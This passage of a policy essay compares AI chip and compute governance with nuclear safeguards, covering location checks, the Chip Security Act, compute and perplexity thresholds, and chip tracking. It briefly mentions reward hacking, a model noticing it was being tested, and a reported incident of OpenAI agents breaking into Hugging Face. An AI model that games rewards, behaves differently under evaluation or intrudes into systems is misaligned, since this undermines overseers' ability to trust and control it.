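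greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a valid answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. It could still be in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, and a second server in one of those countries would narrow the area.

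A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy networks add delays. The servers therefore have to be fairly close to the data centers. Avellar and Grunewald also accept that a determined adversary could interfere with the timing or take control of a server. In response, they would place more servers near high-risk countries and require owners to register each chip at a specific location. Registration would also help show whether a chip is where it should be, since a chip found in Malaysia may belong there or may have been sold to a buyer in Norway.

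A location check works only when a chip is running and connected to a network. It cannot find a chip in a warehouse or a shipping container, so a diversion on the way to the data center would go unnoticed until the chip failed to report. Even then, the chip may be broken, switched off or in another country, and someone has to find out which, much as a nuclear inspector investigates a broken seal.

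### How ready the methods are

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking a chip's location that they think the United States could put into practice in about a year. They call a method "novel" if the technology or legal framework exists but nobody uses the method for export controls yet.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
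| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by response time | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are expert judgments without error rates. Of the three methods Avellar and Grunewald consider highly effective, only on-site inspection is in regular use, and it takes the most labor. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully close the gap in its resources. They would let accredited private auditors do much of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet.

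Location checks look relatively cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

The check works only if each chip's key stays secret, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that a skilled adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Before sale, the chipmaker would run a special program on every chip and record the results. Later, the chip would run the program again at a server's request, and the server would compare the new results with the record.

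Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two starting values, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 percent. Using the better match of two runs raised the figure to 100 percent, with a lower confidence bound of 98.5 percent.

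Those results are good for 24 chips but not yet good enough for a national system. If the single-run error of 1.2 percent held across 100,000 chips, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 of them, and chips become harder to tell apart as their number grows. Tee and Happel say researchers still have to test whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use.

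Timing is also a difficulty because the program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would be uncertain by more than 4,000 kilometers, which is greater than the distance between Singapore and Shanghai. A usable version would have to run much faster or with almost no variation in running time.

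Methods for checking what chips are doing vary widely in how ready they are for use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware-related methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The methods rated "currently deployable" include cloud companies' billing records and, if the data center cooperates, software that recognizes AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site, but no published study gives the rate of false alarms when they are used to detect training.

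Tamper-resistant counters inside the chip, which would measure training compute directly, still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. The methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof hardware, because it would be enough if tampering left a trace, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

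### What Nvidia has already shipped

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, customers who chose to install the tool could use it to monitor their chips across several data centers, and it could also indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia would not say at the time whether it could prevent smuggling.

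On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records feed into the bureau's audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and it has created a chief compliance officer post that will report to both Huang and the board.

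This is the closest thing to a working registry with location checks, but a private company runs it and decides whom it covers. The 100,000 chips are a small share of the total, since Colossus 2 alone has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A buyer who intends to divert chips also has a strong reason to avoid the customers that must use the tool, so its records will be most complete for the companies that officials worry about least.

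### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks mandatory. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the vote as 42 to 0.

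The committee's text gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip to a country of concern. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it could consist of site inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chip itself. The secretary would choose among these options, which differ greatly in strength.

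Supporters of the bill argue that smuggling continues under the present rules and that the technology to detect it exists. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a way to stop adversaries from getting the most advanced American technology. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* made a similar case after prosecutors announced another smuggling plot in March. Huang's admission in December strengthens the claim about smuggling, and the modest cost estimates for location checks help support the claim about technology.

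The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although verifying the location of cooperative customers' chips is easier than catching smugglers.

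Nvidia had publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that building backdoors and remote shutdown switches into chips would help hackers. The committee's text does not require either, and a chip can answer a location request without accepting commands. But buyers may doubt that a chip that reports its location cannot also be controlled remotely. A week before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, which Nvidia denied having. When senators moved to add the bill to the annual defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced it and two related measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

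Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare, and that its deadlines are too long. The IAEA announces many routine nuclear inspections in advance, contrary to Rehman's claim that they are random or at very short notice. But it can also arrive unannounced, and the quoted text does not clearly allow that.

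The Chip Security Act's chances of passing improved in the second half of 2026. In July, *Tech* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that leaders planned to put it in the Senate's version of the defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to include all three. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and its leaders expected to release this year's text within days. As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. If it passes by the end of the month, Commerce will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

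### Do faster chips face stricter tracking?

None of these proposals sorts chips into classes with different tracking duties. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act applies one requirement to every covered chip. Hendrycks and colleagues would license all high-end chips in the same way. Other schemes do vary the duty, but according to something other than the chip:

- Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and start return requests in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.
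- Nvidia's tracking requirement depends on whether the customer is a foreign company that rents out chips.
- The bureau requires data centers with a special "validated end user" status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.
- Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require monitoring for any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s.

The US performance bands come closest to uranium enrichment levels, but their duties apply to the sale of a chip. They do not set how often anyone must check where the chip is afterwards, whereas uranium's enrichment level affects how often the material must be checked.

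One reason for the difference is cost. The IAEA has to ration its inspectors' time, but an automatic request costs about the same for a slow chip as for a fast one, so once the servers are running, checking slower chips less often saves little. Inspections and return requests are expensive enough to ration, and a regulator could ration them by chip speed as well as destination. The Chip Security Act appears to allow this, since the commerce secretary chooses the mechanism. Commerce could require signed location checks for chips in the upper performance band and accept a company's statement for those in the lower one.

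## What each threshold measures, and whether it stays valid

Tracking faster chips or larger training runs more strictly makes sense only if speed and size are good guides to what people could do with them. For uranium, enrichment is a good guide. An inspector can measure it from a small sample, and nobody can raise it by adding more uranium of the same enrichment. Most civil uses need much lower enrichment than weapons do, and the physics behind those needs doesn't change. Enriched lithium may lack this gap between civil and military levels, and measures of computing lack most of the advantages of uranium enrichment.

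| What the rule covers | Measured quantity | Where an inspector finds it | Effect of combining two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium or lithium | Share of one isotope | In a sample | The mixture's level lies between the two |
| AI chips | Total processing performance (TPP) | On the data sheet or in a test of the chip | Speeds add up, minus losses in the links |
| Training runs | Total operations | In the records of the developer or cloud company | Two models remain two models, but further training of one model adds to its total |

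### Samples, tests and records

A drum of uranium enriched to 4 percent gives the same laboratory result whether it left the enrichment plant last week or ten years ago. A chip's design likewise fixes its top speed, which any later owner can test. Training compute, however, depends on how the chips were used. The same H100s might have trained one huge model or a hundred small ones, and counting the chips would not show which.

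Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At 40 percent utilization the weekly figure falls to about 7.5 × 10¹⁹, so reaching the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 132,500 chip-weeks. A developer could get there in several ways:

| A100 chips | Running time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
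| 132,500 | 1 week | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 13,250 | 10 weeks | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2,550 | 1 year | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest of these clusters has 52 times as many chips as the smallest, but the law treats the three runs identically. An inspector who had counted the chips would still need to know how long they ran, how efficiently, and on which model. Examining the finished model would provide only some of this information, because its weights do not record the number of training tokens.

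Regulators who did not observe a training run can still assess how much compute it used if there are good records, such as cloud companies' billing records. Tax officials similarly assess last year's income without having watched anyone earn it. A developer planning a run that costs millions of dollars also has its own reasons to track its compute use.

Outsiders without those records can badly misjudge a model's training compute. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

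One of those outsiders was Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates on the forum LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov accepted that some of them had probably taken less than 10²⁶, though Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. The revision moved his estimate for those Opus models from above the threshold in California's law to below it.

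### Grade or amount?

Mixing a tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent with another tonne at 4 percent makes two tonnes at 4 percent. Mixing equal weights at 4 percent and 20 percent makes uranium at 12 percent. A country with a thousand tonnes of ordinary reactor fuel therefore has no highly enriched uranium until it enriches some of that fuel further, so inspectors pay close attention to enrichment plants.

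Slower chips, by contrast, can be combined to match a faster one. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under a US threshold, and it has a TPP of 2,368. Seven of them have a combined TPP of 16,576, slightly more than one H100. The chips lose some of that speed because they have to exchange results. If they lost a fifth, a buyer would need nine H20s instead of seven to match an H100. Slower chips therefore make a large cluster more expensive but don't limit its size.

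There is still a case for grading chips, because using slower ones can add a large cost. A cluster of slower chips needs more machines, electricity, space and cabling, and the losses tend to grow with the number of chips that have to work together. Performance density also behaves like enrichment. These are good reasons to control sales of the fastest chips, but weaker reasons to assume that a site with only slow chips is harmless. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on chips whose connections Nvidia had deliberately slowed.

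The amount of uranium is therefore a better model for computing power than its enrichment level. The IAEA's significant quantities are amounts, which can be added together. Five drums that each contain 5 kilograms of uranium-235 hold 25 kilograms in total. The newer rules and proposals for chips also count amounts. The US rule on rented computing applies above a combined 12 million TPP, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of linked chips with more capacity than 16 H100s.

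Even so, chips can be reused, while a kilogram of uranium-235 can be used only once. At 40 percent utilization, the 758 H100s that make up 12 million TPP would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just under the EU's higher threshold, and the same number again the next year. A limit on chips therefore limits total training compute only if the rule also specifies a period of time.

A significant quantity also has a physical basis, whereas nobody knows of a corresponding amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

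Training runs are more like enrichment in that ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each do not combine into one model trained with 10²⁶. But a developer can train an existing model further, so a single model can reach a high total over several runs. A threshold that covered only the latest run would miss this total, which is why California's law also counts the developer's later fine-tuning.

### The gap between civil and dangerous uses

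Most civil uranium fuel is enriched far below the level of direct-use material. Reactor designs that need nearly 20 percent enrichment are narrowing that gap, and it is narrower still if critics are right that the danger begins at about 12 percent. For now, a 60 percent sample from a plant that supplies power stations still needs an explanation.

For lithium, it is unclear whether such a gap exists, because some fusion designs require 90 percent enrichment and governments have not published what their weapons programs require. The answer may depend on whether reactors that run on natural lithium succeed.

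AI has no gap of this kind, because the models that regulators most want to examine, the most capable ones, are also commercial products with enormous civil use. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that better text prediction has come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Skill at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who attack it, so a large training run indicates ability but gives almost no information about purpose.

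A compute threshold can still be useful for separating models too weak to matter from models worth testing, which is the only use Heim and Koessler propose for it. This requires a gap between small and large models, and one exists. Grok 4 took more than a thousand times the compute of the small "Model E" in the European Commission's guidelines. However, a large training run would then only be a reason to test the model, whereas an unexpected uranium sample can justify an accusation.

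The dispute is then about how low to set the threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish argued that the higher figure misses capable models. He said regulation did not cover the Hugging Face incident because it relied on that figure alone. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

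David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued this is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, and that the costs for smaller developers could give better-funded laboratories an edge.

How far 10²⁵ is below the frontier depends on the developer. It is a hundredth of Sacks's figure for leading models but more than a tenth of what Anthropic says it used for most of its 2026 models. A revenue test like those in California and New York would address much of Sacks's concern about small companies. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently, but a company of its size can handle the paperwork far more easily than a newcomer. Sacks's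 point would therefore be a strong objection to a law without a revenue test.

### What a given amount of compute can do

Uranium enriched to 19 percent has the same nuclear properties as it had in 1957, so if governments one day decide that 20 percent is the wrong threshold, it will be because they know more or judge differently. The natural level of lithium-6, where export control starts, is similarly stable. The meaning of a compute threshold, however, changes as chips, training methods and ways of using models improve.

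At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 132,500 chip-weeks on A100s, 42,000 on H100s and 18,000 on B200s. A rule that counted chips without adjusting for their speed would therefore allow about seven times as much training on B200s as on A100s. The law's threshold counts operations, so faster chips don't change it, but they let more developers afford to reach it.

As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite a fall of two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Joe Biden's order set its reporting threshold at that level, would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in October 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

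Epoch AI estimates this effect from a trend in model capabilities and data on training compute, using statistics to separate improvement due to more compute from improvement due to better software. Its capabilities index puts the results of many tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score accelerated by about 90 percent in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

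Such later training can take little compute for the improvement it brings. Heim and Koessler cite research that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, even though its training compute is well below the EU's higher threshold.

Developers can also let a model use more compute when it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁶. The second answer may be much better, but the extra operations don't count as training compute. By contrast, using 4 percent uranium more intensively doesn't make it behave like 40 percent uranium.

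机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for any single run. Compute would still matter for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the size of one run would no longer show how capable the resulting model could be.

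As backslashN argued in December, this would weaken a treaty that relies on monitoring large clusters, because computing power outside the monitored sites could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and new methods made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, which remains out of reach for small groups. Nesov's numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A falling requirement gives governments less time without making every limit useless at once.

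Regulators can also revise a threshold. Heim and Koessler expect efficiency to weaken the connection between compute and risk gradually, which would leave time to respond. They give reasons to raise a threshold as well as to lower it. A regulator could raise it if tests show that models above it pose little risk, if cheaper computing brings too many small developers above it, or if society becomes better at coping with attacks and failures. Regulators have to weigh these reasons for raising it against the spread of better methods, so a simple schedule of yearly cuts would not be right.

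Technical definitions in other laws have failed as technology changed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing an orbit, which the ban did not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording only in 1979. In 1992, the US Congress wrote detailed rules for digital tape recorders, and a court later found that they did not cover an early MP3 player because it copied music from a computer's hard drive.

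The article also gives the best argument for crude measures. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. A compute threshold can be useful for the same reason, as long as someone checks whether it still covers the models it was written for.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the model itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

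log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Researchers also call this figure "pretraining loss" when they measure it before reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test text taken from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes the proposal for developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability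 to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

Perplexity has two advantages over training compute. An auditor with access to the pretrained model could measure it again without relying on the developer's account of how the model was trained. Perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations misses.

However, the result depends on the test. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores vary with the training data and with how a model's software splits text into tokens. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the scores Anthropic published in December are not comparable with OpenAI's because each company used its own data and units. By contrast, two competent laboratories should agree on the enrichment of the same uranium. Using a common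 test text and adjusting for how each model splits it into tokens would remove part of the problem for AI.

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but sees three drawbacks in using them as a limit. One is that they leave out reinforcement learning. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, with these results:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
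|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how they finish pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. This kind of trick doesn't work with uranium, because diluting it to lower its enrichment level also makes it less useful for a weapon.

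The remaining drawback is that a cap on pretraining could push developers toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. In an automated audit of four Claude models, misaligned behavior fell as the models grew, from a score of 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak because it covers one company's models and the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

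Ivanov measured how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. The ratio is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same were true of closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially if a cap led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

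Developers could also reach a perplexity limit much sooner than the people who set it planned. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. An unreleased OpenAI model had a log-perplexity of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would need about a year and a half to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but only about eleven weeks at the later one.

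The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. That is plausible, but a regulator who set a limit by extrapolating from the slow years would still have underestimated later progress. 机器之心 also reports METR's finding that progress in capability scores sped up less than progress in loss, so the relationship between loss and capability can change.

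Kaplan would combine several measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would cover much of what perplexity doesn't measure, but a developer can get a capability score only after training the model. The score also depends on the test conditions. For example, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so its comparison is uneven.

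### Copies

If someone removes 25 kilograms of enriched uranium from a store, the next inventory should show the loss. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the developer would still have the original.

Copying a trained model is also much easier than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. Anyone may download the public models in Ivanov's comparison, which have as many as a trillion parameters.

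Running a copied model still requires chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, and serving millions of users takes many more. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely someone uses a stolen or published model. They are much less effective against a small group that needs to run only one copy, since 13 H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers.

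## General-purpose chips and the number to be tracked

The world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), so thirteen H100s are a tiny fraction of the total. Critics of the nuclear comparison often object that nobody could track so many chips, or that AI chips have too many ordinary uses for governments to treat them like a weapons material. The strength of either objection depends on where the tracking would start and what it would require of owners.

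### Factories and enrichment plants

For counting purposes, a chip factory corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a chip corresponds to the enriched material. People sometimes contrast the millions of AI chips with the few plants that enrich uranium, but this compares a product with the factories that make a different product.

The IAEA's *Annual Report 2023 Annex Information* lists 20 enrichment plants under safeguards. Seventeen were in countries whose agreements cover all their nuclear material. The other three were in nuclear-armed countries, which choose the sites they offer for inspection, so the list leaves out any plants they did not offer.

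The supply chain for advanced AI chips has very few companies at several stages, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out:

| Stage | Producers |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, for almost all of them |
| Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in one unit | Mainly TSMC |

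The table gives the number of companies, some of which run several factories. Koopmanschap and Barten say only that the world has a "handful" of the relevant plants and suppliers. Still, the number of places where inspectors would have to count new chips looks closer to the number of enrichment plants than to the number of chips. Packaging plants would be a convenient place to count because they join processors to high-bandwidth memory, and processors with that memory are mostly for AI and other heavy computing, while processor factories also make chips for phones and laptops.

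Having few producers helps only if their governments cooperate. Most of these companies are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, but China also makes AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory whose output inspectors could not track, which in China would require the government's consent. Barnett also considers whether a new manufacturing method could let many more factories make AI chips. This seems unlikely to happen soon, because new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature.

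### Chips, material and sites

The IAEA also tracks a very large stock of nuclear material. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists 240,530 significant quantities under safeguards, at 1,388 facilities and other locations. The IAEA's breakdown for the end of 2023 shows that plutonium in used fuel and reactor cores made up 79 percent of the total. Highly enriched uranium accounted for only 158 significant quantities, less than a tenth of 1 percent.

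The number of chips can't be compared directly with the number of significant quantities, because a significant quantity is an amount of material rather than a single item. The US rule on rented computing allows a rough conversion, because its threshold equals the computing power of about 758 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten give their total of 20.2 million in "chips", but Epoch AI, their source, usually counts in H100-equivalents. If the total is in H100-equivalents, the world's stock is about 26,600 times the US threshold, and that figure is roughly a ninth of the number of significant quantities. With the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, the figure is nearly 1.3 million, about five times the number of significant quantities.

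An inspectorate's workload depends more on the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate includes data centers that do no AI work, but is probably too low because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. Even so, it suggests that there are roughly as many large data centers as places under IAEA safeguards. For data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000.

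The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of what this difference could cost. In 2023 the agency spent about €190 million on nuclear verification, including extra contributions from governments, or about €139,000 for each facility or other area under safeguards. At that average, checking 1,325 data centers would cost about €184 million a year, and checking 30,000 about €4.2 billion. The real costs could be quite different, since data centers don't need uranium sampling but might need more frequent checks. Still, an inspectorate for the largest data centers could be about the size of the IAEA's, while one for every site with 100 H100s would probably have to be many times larger.

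Inspectors could not examine every chip by hand. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Checking 20 million chips once a year would take more than 800 times as many checks. Inspectors would instead have to check a sample of the chips, seal groups of machines, or use the electronic location checks that researchers have proposed. The IAEA already automates some of its monitoring, and in 2024 it collected 1,927 streams of safeguards data remotely from unattended equipment at 167 facilities.

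### Tracing chips to their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some unknown. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

"Traced" here means estimated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales and divides them among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and media reports, without following individual chips. For instance, Epoch AI's *Methodology* draws on Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-center revenue. Recorded sales can precede use by weeks or months, because a manufacturer may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server builder. Epoch AI's figures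 for China also exclude smuggled chips.

Locating the chips is harder. The data centers that Epoch AI had identified held only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million, partly because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. This low share is compatible with Barnett's belief that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, because owners and local officials may know about sites that outside researchers have not found. A law requiring owners to declare their data centers could therefore reveal much more than public research has.

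A few companies could supply most of that information. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If those five companies reported accurately, a registry would cover most of the world's AI computing power even without reports from small companies.

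Tracking a high percentage of chips could still leave a dangerous gap because, as Barnett warns, the absolute amount of untracked hardware also matters. If the total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a registry that covered 99 percent would miss about 202,000. If those were connected in one cluster and ran at 40 percent utilization, they could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about ten weeks. Nuclear accounting also has to be nearly complete, since 1 percent of the material under safeguards is about 2,400 significant quantities.

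### New chips and undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well an international agreement could be enforced if its threshold fell. Governments might have to lower it as training methods improve. Enforcement would involve preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips would remain feasible. Inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. The same record would work whether the agreement covered groups of 10,000 chips or groups of 100. A small theft would matter more under a lower threshold, and a less advanced factory might eventually be able to make chips good enough for a violation. But they expect that even a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than a data center just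 above the same threshold.

Declared sites could also still be monitored, but this would cost more as the number of sites grew. Switching off the chips would be a last resort, as it is in the draft treaty.

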